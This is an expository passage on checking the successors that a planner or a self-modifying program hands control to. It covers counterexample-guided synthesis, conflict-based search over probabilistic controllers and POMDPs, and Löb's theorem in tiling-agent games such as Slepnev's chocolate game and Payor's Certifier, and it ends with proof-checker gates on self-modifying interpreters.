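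A verifier that reports only counterexamples below a fixed size is strictly weaker than an unrestricted one. Suppose the target set contains either every whole number or all but one. If the learner proposes the set of every number, an unrestricted verifier can return the missing one. A verifier limited to numbers below 1,000 returns no counterexample if the missing number is 5,000. Correct examples cannot settle the question either, because a number the learner has not yet seen might appear later. A planner that simulates each successor for 1,000 steps has the same limitation, since it cannot detect misbehavior that first occurs at step 1,001.

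The fourth kind of counterexample must be smaller than some correct example that has already appeared. This resembles the industrial practice of testing a system only for as long as its longest known good run. Jha and Seshia conclude that a verifier restricted to these counterexamples is weaker than an unrestricted one if the learner has unlimited memory. If the learner's memory is limited, each verifier allows it to learn some classes of programs that it can't learn with the other. The restricted verifier's answers depend on the examples so far, so a learner can use them to recover information it no longer stores.

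A conventional synthesizer keeps a formula that describes every program not yet ruled out, so it can't repeat a mistake. A language model that proposes programs keeps no such record. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system for writing access-control policies, notes that a model can read a counterexample and still repeat an old failure in its next attempt. A search for successors would therefore need to check each of the model's proposals against the list of counterexamples before sending it to the planner. Still, in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), counterexamples substantially improved language models' ability to infer regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings), especially when the verifier supplied them in clusters.

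### Rejecting a whole family at once

When W fails at b = 0, the planner can report a conflict as well as the state. A conflict is a set of choices that guarantees rejection whatever the rest of the program does. Here it is the single choice to work at b = 0, because working with an empty battery breaks the robot for good. This conflict rules out four of the eight behaviours and half of the 714 programs before the planner calculates any more values.

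The next candidate, C, produces a second conflict, the choice to charge at b = 2. Only CWW and CCW avoid both conflicts, so the search has the complete every-state rule after rejecting two programs.

Conflicts are larger when a program fails by a small margin. With a tolerance of 0.05, the planner can reject CCW just because it charges at b = 1. Even if the program were optimal from then on, its value there would be 0.9 × 5.737 = 5.163, which is 0.1 below the optimum. With a tolerance of 0.5, one wasted step is not enough, so the planner also has to use the program's choice to work at b = 2, which brings the robot back to b = 1 to waste another step. The conflict then contains two choices, so it rules out fewer programs.

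*Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) gives a general framework for searches that consult an oracle, an outside program such as the planner. It distinguishes answers that guide the search, such as a conflict, from answers that confirm a solution is correct, such as the planner's acceptance of a program.

### Searching millions of controllers

Češka, Hensel and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches*, used conflicts to search for programs that act in uncertain environments. Once the gaps in a partial program are filled, the program and its environment form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The partial program therefore describes a family of Markov chains, one for each way of filling the gaps. Their verifier calculates whether one chain in the family meets the requirements. If the chain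 fails, the verifier looks for a small part of it that is enough to prove the failure. The gaps that affect this part form the conflict.

The experiments mostly set requirements that no candidate could meet, so the search had to rule out the entire family. One family had 9 gaps and about 260,000 candidate controllers, which balance a device's power use against its performance. The method was 100 times faster than checking every candidate when the requirement was 30% beyond the best achievable result, and 23 times faster when it was 5% beyond. For a family of 6.8 million strategies for breaking into a computer network, the speed-up fell from 2,200 times to 250 and then 5 as the requirement moved from 30% to 20% to 10% beyond the best result. This is a problem for mapping an accepted set, because the candidates close to the boundary take longest to rule out.

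This method's counterexamples had to hold for every way of completing the chain, including ways that no candidate used. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) removed this weakness. In its example, a system makes two choices and must keep the probability of reaching an unwanted state to 0.3 or less. A bad first choice gives a probability of at least 0.6, and a bad second choice adds another 0.2, so the candidate that makes both bad choices has a probability of 0.8. The older method's counterexample depends on both choices, so it rules out only that candidate. The newer method has already established that a bad first choice leads to at least 0.6 whatever the second choice is, so it rules out two of the four candidates.

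The newer method gets such bounds from an easier problem, in which the program may fill the same gap differently in different states. The best and worst results in the easier problem bound the results of every real candidate. The method uses these bounds to reject or split families, much as the search for small decision trees did. This is called abstraction refinement, and the researchers combined it with counterexamples in a hybrid that gives more time to whichever technique is currently eliminating candidates faster. The next table gives times for the harder of two requirements on each problem, using CEGIS alone, abstraction refinement alone, and the hybrid:

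| Problem | Candidates | CEGIS | Abstraction refinement | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 65,000 | 93 s | 540 s | 33 s |
| Maze | 1 million | 6,069 s | 26 s | 9 s |
| Power management | 43 million | 2,782 s | 81 s | 76 s |
| Pole | 1.3 million | over 2 hours | 23 s | 6 s |
| Herman's protocol | 500 | over 2 hours | 269 s | 29 s |

The hybrid handled the 43 million power controllers in about 2,900 rounds. Herman's protocol lets a ring of identical computers recover from a faulty state by using coin flips. In a larger version with 3.1 million candidates, the hybrid cut the time to find the best protocol from a day to minutes. The PAYNT tool offers all three strategies.

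### Controllers that cannot see everything

A successor may have to act without knowing the exact state of the world. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, searched for controllers for such problems, called partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A finite-state controller has a small number of memory settings, or nodes. Its current node and latest observation together determine its action and next node. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) explains how to evaluate such a controller. The controller and the world together form a Markov chain, each state of which pairs a state of the world with a node, so a planner can calculate the controller's value exactly.

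The search has an inner loop that looks for a good controller of a given size and an outer loop that adds memory where it is likely to help. The cheap controller from the earlier battery example shows how this works. It has no memory, and its sensor reports only whether the battery is full. Suppose the planner uses the start-state test with a tolerance of 0.4:

1. The inner loop first solves an easier problem in which the controller can see the exact battery level. The best policy is CWW, but it requires different actions at b = 0 and b = 1, which the real sensor cannot tell apart.
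2. The loop splits the family by what the controller does when the battery is not full. The best controller that charges is CCW, which falls 0.474 short. The best that works is WWW, which falls 3.837 short. The planner rejects both halves.
3. The outer loop adds a second node for use when the battery is not full, since that is where the ideal policy needs two actions. The controller can now alternate between working and charging, which gives the same run as CWW and no shortfall.

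The every-state test would still reject this controller, because it breaks the robot if the battery is empty while its memory is set to "work".

The planner can also use the bounds to accept a whole family of controllers without checking each one. If the worst policy in the easier problem meets the requirement, so does every controller in the family. For the original robot, the worst behaviour that charges at b = 0 and works at b = 2 is CCW. It passes the every-state test with a tolerance of 0.55, so the planner can accept every program in this family.

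In a navigation problem called Hallway, an earlier numerical optimization method took 3,345 seconds to find a controller that reached the goal in about 15.1 steps on average, using 14 extra nodes. Andriushchenko and colleagues' method found one that needed 16.1 steps and one extra node in under a second, and one that needed 14.9 steps in 156 seconds. The comparison is approximate because the two groups used slightly different versions of the problem. The newer method failed to find good controllers for some models with many observations. On most of the problems, abstraction alone did as well as the hybrid. But on a large grid where the easier problem was 15 times bigger than a typical candidate's Markov chain, the hybrid found a good controller in 3 seconds, while abstraction alone found none in 30 minutes.

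Later work has changed each part of the loop. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) integrates a logic solver more closely with the calculation of probabilities. On problems where one policy had to work in several possible worlds, its method solved as many as an extended version of PAYNT's abstraction method, and each solved 16 that the other did not. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) uses the world in which the current controller does worst as the counterexample, and adjusts the controller to do better there. This would suit a planner that is unsure which world its successor will face.

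Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, to propose candidates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025), the verifier returns starting conditions from which a battery controller violates its specification, and the learner retrains on them. The verifier works from data, so its approval holds only with a chosen probability and confidence.

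In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu, Magill and colleagues started from neural networks, which are hard to verify directly, and used counterexamples to search for a deterministic program and an inductive invariant, a set of states that the program never leaves once it is inside. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, the program is safe for runs of any length. For CWW, the set of states in which the robot still works is an invariant. This proves that CWW never breaks the robot, but C has the same invariant and earns nothing, so a planner would also need a bound on value. *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also uses CEGIS to find a mathematical certificate, then computes a policy from that certificate, when the transition probabilities are known only to within a range.

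### Learning the acceptance rule

The same loop can search for the boundary itself. The unknown is now a rule that predicts the planner's verdict:

```
there is a rule R such that, for every program p,
    R(p) = planner(p)
```

The learner proposes a rule, and the counterexample is a program on which the rule is wrong. Suppose that a rule for the robot can require charging, require working, or allow either at each battery level. This gives 27 possible rules. With the every-state test, the loop could run as follows:

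1. The learner starts with an accepted behaviour, CWW, and proposes the strictest rule that allows it: charge at b = 0 and work at b = 1 and b = 2.
2. The planner reports CCW, which it accepts but the rule rejects. The learner drops the requirement at b = 1.
3. The planner finds no program on which the new rule is wrong, so the loop ends.

With the start-state test, the planner would also report WCW, and the learner would drop the requirement at b = 0. The rule would then require only working at b = 2, and the planner would report WWW, which this rule accepts but the planner rejects. None of the 27 rules accepts the first three behaviours and rejects the fourth, so the learner would have to allow rules that contain "or", such as "work at b = 2, and charge at b = 0 or b = 1".

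Under the every-state test, the planner can more easily find rules that are too lenient than rules that are too strict. To show that a rule is too lenient, it needs one program that the rule accepts and one state in which that program fails. To show that a rule is too strict, it needs a program that the rule rejects but that passes in every state. Finding such a program is the original synthesis problem, so it may require a complete CEGIS loop inside each round of the outer loop.

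Jha and Seshia describe a type of query that postpones this work. The learner looks for two rules that fit all the verdicts so far, finds a program on which they disagree, and asks the planner about that program alone. For example, the boundary pair CWW / WWW leaves four of the 27 rules, which differ only in whether they require working at b = 1 and at b = 2. The planner accepts CCW, which tests the requirement at b = 1, and rejects CWC, which tests it at b = 2. After four verdicts, only the correct rule remains.

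But the start-state test gives the same verdicts on all four programs, although it also accepts WCW. If the planner used that test, the learner would wrongly settle on the same rule. The learner therefore still needs a final query for any program that contradicts the rule. Otherwise it will not detect that none of its 27 rules can express the planner's real test.

Angluin's L\* algorithm uses both kinds of question to learn a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of symbols and accepts or rejects it. It uses them to get verdicts on single sequences and to find errors in its current guess. There are only finitely many programs up to any fixed size, so some automaton recognizes exactly the accepted ones, but it may be very large.

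The teaching dimension of a finite set of rules is the number of examples a perfectly helpful teacher would need to identify the hardest rule in the set. It is four for the robot's 27 rules. Jha and Seshia showed that a loop that learns from examples and counterexamples cannot guarantee success with fewer examples than this, and that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The learner saves verdicts only by assuming that the planner's rule has a simple form. If it allowed any of the 256 possible ways of dividing the eight behaviours into accepted and rejected, it would need all eight verdicts.

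## Endorsing a successor by proof

A planner cannot calculate a successor's value if the world is too large, or if the successor is itself a capable planner whose choices are hard to predict. It can still look for a proof, from agreed axioms, that the successor is acceptable. One proof can cover more cases than any planner could check one at a time. For example, the program "if b<1 then C else W" makes the robot work only when its battery has some charge, so it never breaks the robot, whatever the size of the battery. Proofs also suit the Vingean principle because they don't require the planner to predict the successor's individual actions.

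A proof establishes that a successor is acceptable, but a failed search for a proof does not establish that it is unacceptable. A longer proof might exist, or the successor might be acceptable even though the axioms are too weak to prove it. The planner will therefore reject some good programs.

### Searching for programs and proofs together

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for an agent that rewrites itself when it can prove that this is worthwhile. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) notes that the machine may rewrite any part of its own code once an internal proof searcher has justified the change. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting program, the utility it should maximize and what its designers know about the environment. While it acts, the machine also searches for a proof that switching to a certain new program now gives a higher expected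 utility than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so if the axioms are correct, the machine would not do better by waiting once it finds such a proof.

Marcus Hutter's AIXItl uses proofs differently. It is a computable version of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own value. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proved never to overestimate their value. For each decision, it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. A bad program can pass the proof test by giving low estimates, but AIXItl will rarely follow it. Each extra bit of program length doubles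 the number of possible programs, so AIXItl is far too slow to use.

AIXItl chooses again at every step, so it never hands over control for good. A Gödel machine might hand control to a program that will approve further rewrites by proof, and it would then have to reason about proofs its successor has not yet found. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) introduced a paper on this problem he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff. He considered Schmidhuber's criterion for switching underspecified.

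Yudkowsky wanted proofs because the risks of repeated self-modification can add up. If each modification had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand modifications would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Testing can leave such a separate risk at every step, but if the axioms behind the proofs are true, another modification adds no significant risk. Other researchers have settled for less certainty. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, approximate Schmidhuber's design with coding agents and judge modifications by benchmark results.

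### Löb's theorem

To reason about a successor's proofs, a planner has to be able to state that a proof exists. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how ordinary arithmetic can do this. Every proof can be encoded as a whole number, so "there is a proof of A" becomes a statement about numbers. The standard axioms for whole numbers are called Peano arithmetic, or PA. Let □A be the arithmetical sentence that PA proves A. Three facts hold for any sentences A and B:

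1. If PA proves A, then PA also proves □A.
2. PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
3. PA proves that □A implies □□A.

It would be convenient if PA also proved □A → A for every A, which would mean that PA could vouch for its own proofs. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If PA proves □A → A for some sentence A, then PA already proves A itself. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability:

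```
Assume PA proves □A → A. Then PA also proves:
1.  L ↔ (□L → A)        by the choice of L
2.  □L → □(□L → A)      from 1
3.  □L → (□□L → □A)     from 2
4.  □L → □□L            by the third fact
5.  □L → □A             from 3 and 4
6.  □L → A              from 5 and the assumption
7.  L                   from 6 and 1
8.  □L                  from 7, by the first fact
9.  A                   from 6 and 8
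```

If A is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A states that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1 and is therefore inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* gives an example of how this affects agents. A machine is allowed to act once it has established a sentence A, and it builds an assistant to search for a proof. The assistant uses the same axioms as the machine and reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows □A but can't infer A, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows what the result will be. The machine has the same problem with its own reasoning if it has a short proof that an astronomically long proof of A exists.

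### The chocolate game

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (Slepnev, 2017) reduces the problem of trusting successors to a small game. A program X is either offered chocolate or given the source code of another program, Y, and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it accepts chocolate, every successor it would accept also accepts chocolate, every successor those would accept does too, and so on. The winners are the hereditarily endorsed programs, with accepting chocolate as the test of acceptable behaviour. To keep the game simple, Slepnev gives X an oracle for whether PA proves a given sentence.

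He begins with three programs that say yes to chocolate, which can be named after how they treat successors:

- The Refuser accepts no successor.
- The Copier accepts Y only if Y has exactly the same source code as the Copier.
- The Prover accepts Y only if PA proves that Y is a winner.

All three win, assuming that PA is sound, which means that everything it proves is true. But the Refuser can never improve, and the Copier would reject a copy of itself with one extra space. The Prover is more flexible, but it cannot accept itself. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gives the argument, which goes as follows when win(Y) means that Y is a winner:

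1. The Prover accepts Y exactly when □win(Y) is true. The Prover is therefore a winner if and only if □win(Y) → win(Y) holds for every Y.
2. Suppose that the Prover accepts itself. Then PA proves that the Prover is a winner, so PA proves □win(Y) → win(Y) for every Y.
3. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. PA proves that this program is not a winner, so it follows from step 2 that PA also proves "PA does not prove win(Y)".
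4. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including win(Y). By ruling this out, PA has proved its own consistency.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA then also proves 0 = 1. This is impossible if PA is sound, so the Prover does not accept itself.

The Prover is a good successor that its own test rejects, so it is not reflectively consistent. Many other programs have the same problem. A program that accepts any successor PA proves to be a winner would accept one that refuses chocolate if PA were inconsistent, so PA would have to prove its own consistency to show that the program wins. The Prover does accept the Refuser and the Copier, because neither relies on proofs.

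### Stronger axioms and hidden counters

One way around the Löbian obstacle is to give the first agent stronger axioms than its successor. An agent that uses PA plus the assumption that everything PA proves is true can approve a successor that uses PA alone. But that successor could approve only agents with still weaker axioms, and such chains end after finitely many handovers. Each successor can also prove less than the one before.

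Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain forever without letting the successors' axioms fall below a chosen strength. The first uses an infinite series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each contains the same base theory, such as PA, and has a conditional reason to trust the next:

```
In Tₙ:  if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF,
        then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true
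```

ZF is a standard set of axioms for set theory, stronger than PA. Anyone can check whether a particular number encodes a proof that ZF is inconsistent, so each theory can confirm its own condition and trust the next one. PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, which blocks the argument that would otherwise show the theories to be inconsistent. The drawback is that T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, so an agent that uses T₀ believes ZF is inconsistent.

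The second construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory. It adds a constant κ, which stands for a whole number that the theory doesn't specify, and this rule:

```
if κ > 0 and the theory proves A,
then A is true with κ − 1 in place of κ
```

When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The theory is consistent for every κ, so we can choose one large enough to cover any number of steps we like. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (2014), the agents themselves think they might become inconsistent after step κ, but this doesn't bother them because they care about nothing that happens later. That post tried to extend the step counter to infinite numbers. A commenter suspected that its rule for approving actions was far too permissive,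 because an agent could satisfy it for any action by choosing a large enough number.

Weaver thought the two original constructions were clever but had "a nonstandard flavor", which he suspected was unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. His approach adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. An agent can infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse, and it can't assume that either a sentence about assertibility or its negation is true. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. If the base theory is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible.

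Weaver then lets any agent that may act on A also act on "A is assertible". This solves the problem of the assistant, because the machine can infer "A is assertible" from "A is provable" and act without checking the proof. It also handles a harder case he describes, in which the machine proves only "either A is true or A is provable". Letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A would not help there, since it has proved neither.

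Delegating the power to act is harder because the approval has to come in advance. Weaver's solution uses an infinite series of constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one greater than the next. Agent number i may act if it proves that the action makes its goal assertible κᵢ times over, where twice over would be "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". Each agent can then approve the next. Weaver acknowledges that this solution is also nonstandard, since no series of ordinary whole numbers can go down forever. He mentions a simpler alternative, letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

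In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a related principle into HOL4, software for writing and checking proofs. Their reflection principle lets a user who has shown that a statement is provable in higher-order logic conclude that the statement is true. To justify this step, they assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an extremely large kind of infinite set. This assumption makes the system stronger than the one whose proofs it accepts, so Löb's theorem does not rule the step out. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, they extended the principle to cover model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that can replace themselves.

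Another option is to give up certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. A reply in the discussion of *Seeking collaborators* gives this as a reason for losing interest in the Löbian approach.

### Changing what the planner has to prove

Slepnev kept PA and changed the condition for accepting a successor. His first attempt, which we can call the Conditional, accepts Y if PA proves "if the Conditional is a winner, then Y is a winner". The Conditional accepts itself, because "if the Conditional is a winner, then the Conditional is a winner" is trivially true. Unfortunately, it also accepts every other program:

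1. Let A be the sentence "if the Conditional is a winner, then Y is a winner", for any program Y.
2. Suppose that PA proves A. Then the Conditional accepts Y.
3. If the Conditional is a winner, everything it accepts is a winner, including Y. So A is true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, it proves A.

The Conditional therefore accepts programs that refuse chocolate, and it loses.

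His improved version, the Counter, keeps track of how quickly a program can lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. The Counter accepts Y if PA proves that Y is at least as safe as the Counter, meaning that, for every n, Y cannot lose within n steps if the Counter cannot.

With this change, step 3 of the argument no longer works. If the Counter accepts Y and cannot lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n steps. Löb's theorem would apply only if both numbers were the same. Slepnev shows as follows that the Counter wins. It says yes to chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. PA is sound, so no successor it accepts can lose in one step either, which means that the Counter cannot lose within two steps. Its successors then cannot lose within two steps either, and so on. The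 Counter accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner, so it accepts everything the Prover does.

Slepnev also mentions a program suggested by a correspondent named Wei. The program, called the Subset, accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that the Subset also accepts. Slepnev found a program that the Counter accepts and the Subset rejects, which is enough to show that the Subset rejects the Counter. He left the full relationship between the Counter and the Subset as an exercise.

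The Counter does accept the Subset, which we can show with Löb's theorem. Let B be the sentence "the Subset is at least as safe as the Counter", and suppose that PA proves B. If the Subset accepts Y, then PA proves that Y is at least as safe as the Subset. Since PA also proves B, it proves that Y is at least as safe as the Counter, so the Counter accepts Y too. The Counter therefore accepts everything that the Subset accepts, which makes B true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so Löb's theorem implies that PA proves B.

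| Program | Accepts Y if | Wins | Accepts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | never | yes | no |
| Copier | Y has the same source code | yes | yes |
| Prover | PA proves that Y wins | yes | no |
| Conditional | PA proves that Y wins if the Conditional wins | no | yes |
| Counter | PA proves that Y is at least as safe as the Counter | yes | yes |
| Subset | PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only what the Subset accepts | yes | yes |

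Accepting oneself is therefore poor evidence of being a good successor. The Conditional accepts itself and loses, while the Prover rejects itself and wins.

### Proving that later proofs will exist

Payor's repair stays closer to the Prover. To accept itself, the Prover would have to prove in advance that every proof it might later find, of any length, is correct. Payor instead asks for a proof that, whenever a new successor comes along, there will be a proof that it is safe. This leads to a new definition of a good program, which we can call certified:

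```
win(X):   X says yes to chocolate, and
          for every Y that X accepts, win(Y)

cert(X):  X says yes to chocolate, and
          for every Y that X accepts, □cert(Y)
```

The only difference is the □ in the last line. The Certifier is a program that accepts chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves cert(Y).

The Certifier accepts itself. To be certified, it has to satisfy □cert(Y) → □cert(Y) for every Y, which is trivially true, so PA proves it.

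**The Certifier accepts the Prover.** Let B be the sentence "for every Y, if PA proves win(Y), then PA proves cert(Y)", and suppose that PA proves B. If PA proves win(Y), it also proves win(Z) for any program Z that Y accepts. By B, PA then proves cert(Z). This is the condition for certifying Y, so PA proves cert(Y), and B is true. Löb's theorem again implies that PA proves B. The argument assumes that PA can prove that Y accepts Z, which it can if Y accepts programs only after finding a proof. The argument also shows that the Certifier accepts every program of this kind that the Prover accepts.

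**A program that looks for a proof that a proof exists fails certification.** This program, the Double Certifier, accepts Y if PA proves □cert(Y). For it to be certified, PA would have to prove □□cert(Y) → □cert(Y) for every Y. If Y refuses chocolate, PA proves that cert(Y) is false, so PA would have to prove that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves that it is inconsistent, which a sound theory never does.

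The Certifier and the Double Certifier form a boundary pair, since they differ by a single □. But if PA is sound, any certificate that PA proves to exist does exist, so the Double Certifier is also a winner and the boundary separates two good programs.

We can move this boundary by changing the definition, although Payor does not work this out. If the last line of cert(X) had j copies of □ instead of one, the planner would accept programs that look for proofs nested up to j levels deep, but reject those that go to level j + 1. Payor considered allowing unlimited nesting but expected this to cause problems of its own.

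The position of the □ matters. Suppose we instead called a program approved if it is safe or if PA proves that it is approved. Any provably approved program would then be approved, so by Löb's theorem PA would prove that every program is approved, safe or not. Payor's definition avoids this because it requires a program to say yes to chocolate as well as satisfy the condition about proofs.

One commenter worried that several properties might fit the definition of cert, so that the Certifier would trust exact copies of itself but not versions built on a different property. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all such properties are provably equivalent. Payor notes that the basic idea is about 13 years older than the post and calls the solution brittle. It works because it adds a □ by hand just before another proof search, and Payor would prefer a theory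 that produced this step on its own.

### Classifying agents mechanically

So far, each verdict has needed its own argument, but a computer can produce the verdicts for agents whose rules are formulas in the provability logic GL. This logic deals only with □ and logical connectives such as "and" and "not". Robert Solovay proved that GL captures exactly the general laws that PA can prove about its own provability, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked version of his theorem in the proof language Lean. GL is decidable, so a computer can always determine whether a formula is a theorem.

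For the sentences that describe these agents, the procedure is short. It evaluates each sentence at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on:

- At level 0, □A is true for every A.
- At any higher level, □A is true if A is true at all lower levels.

PA proves a sentence if it is true at every level. The sentence is actually true if it is true from some level onwards. The procedure always finishes, because each sentence that starts with □ can change only once, from true to false.

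Levine illustrates this with FairBot, an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let A be the sentence that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Then A is equivalent to □A. A is true at level 0, and therefore at level 1, and so on, so the two FairBots cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, FairBot's condition is true at level 0 but false from level 1 onwards, so FairBot defects. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, a result Levine found "deeply surprising".

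The same method can classify successors in the chocolate game. Suppose that the game has only five programs: the Refuser, the Prover, the Certifier, the Double Certifier, and the Naysayer, which refuses chocolate and accepts no successor. At each level, the results from lower levels determine which programs each one accepts. We can then find the winners by pruning, as for any other set of programs, and use the definition of cert to find the certified programs:

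| Program | Winner at levels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Certified at levels 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Naysayer | no, no, no, no | no, no, no, no |
| Refuser | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| Prover | no, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| Certifier | no, no, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| Double Certifier | no, no, yes, yes | yes, no, no, yes |

Nothing changes after level 3. All of the programs except the Naysayer are winners, since each is a winner from some level onwards. The Prover accepts only programs that are winners at every level, so it accepts only the Refuser. The Certifier accepts programs that are certified at every level, which are the Refuser, the Prover and itself. It rejects the Double Certifier, which is not certified at levels 1 and 2.

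A search could therefore enumerate acceptance rules by size, as with the robot's programs, and let a computer find the boundary pairs. The verdicts would depend on which programs were in the game, because adding one can change which of the others are winners. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers have already formalized such agents in Lean. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites a library by A. M. Berns that covers agents like FairBot with no limit on proof length, and the paper's own work adds a limit.

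### Proofs of limited length

A real planner can search only for proofs up to some length k. Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to this case in 2019. Let A(k) be a sentence that depends on k, and suppose PA proves that, for all k above some number, A(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then A(k) does have such a proof once k is large enough. So two copies of a length-limited FairBot, which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot, cooperate if their limit is high enough.

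Nobody knows how high the limit has to be in practice. Levine lists this as an open problem, asking how much longer the proof of A can be than the proof of □A → A. With a polynomial bound with explicit constants, a designer would know how long a search to allow. Part of the added length arises because the system has to verify its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the length of such a verification grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the original proof's length. This bound is enough for Critch's theorem but far from a practical estimate.

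Limits also make it harder to trust a program that is safe only because its search for something fails. For example, a successor might accept every modification unless it finds a proof that the modification is harmful. To approve this successor, a planner may have to prove that certain searches will find nothing. Duclaux and colleagues showed that such a proof can be longer than the search limit. Their example is a program that looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. Since the proof system is sound, the search must fail and the program defects, but any proof of this must be longer than k symbols. A planner with the same limit as its successor might therefore reject a safe successor because the proof is slightly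 too long.

They worked out how eight programs play against one another and themselves, which gives 36 pairings. Their Lean proofs settle 34 of these for all sufficiently large limits. The other two depend on an unsolved problem about how many symbols a proof in PA must have to show that PA has no contradiction of up to a given length. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most written by AI agents over about two months.

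The work also corrected a published mistake much like the one in Slepnev's Conditional. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against every opponent once its limit is high enough, though they had stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. A proof that DIMCID defects would make "I cooperate" provably false, and the condition would then be provable whatever the opponent does. Such a proof would therefore lead DIMCID to defect, and by Löb's theorem it does defect.

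## Proof checkers and test suites as gates on self-modifying programs

The agents in the chocolate game search for proofs themselves. A self-modifying program can instead require whoever proposes a change to supply evidence for it. A checker, called a gate, examines the evidence and must approve each change before it takes effect. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, so the gate can be small, and nobody has to trust the proposer.

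Amin divides self-modifying systems into three parts. The substrate is the system that changes, such as an interpreter. The proposer suggests changes, and can be a person, a language model or a search procedure. The gate determines what evidence the proposer must supply, and can be a sandbox, a type checker or a proof checker. The modified substrate corresponds to the candidate successor, and the gate corresponds to the trusted planner. Amin also distinguishes the policy, a condition that each change must meet, from the guarantee, a property that holds after any number of changes.

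Some programming languages of the 1980s let programs rewrite their own interpreters, but the results were very hard to reason about. Amin thinks the idea is worth revisiting because proof checkers have become practical and language models can propose both changes and proofs.

### A number that acts as a function

Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters. The user's program is at level 0, an interpreter at level 1 runs it, another at level 2 runs that interpreter, and so on. In this language, (+ 1 2) applies the function + to 1 and 2. Level 1 keeps its rule for applying functions in an ordinary memory cell, so a program can change how its own function calls work by replacing the rule in that cell.

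The expression (2 3 4) normally fails because 2 is not a function. One proposed rule gives it a meaning:

```
to apply f to some arguments:
    if f is a number, multiply f by all the arguments
    otherwise, use the old rule
```

With this rule, (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate requires a new rule to be a conservative extension of the old one, meaning that every call that gave a result before must still give the same result. The proof has two cases. If f is a number, the old rule gave no result, so there is nothing to preserve. If f is anything else, the new rule applies the old one. The proposer supplies this proof in Lean, the gate admits the change, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

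Another proposed rule doubles every numeric result. It would turn (+ 1 2) into 6, so no valid proof of conservative extension exists, and the gate rejects the rule.

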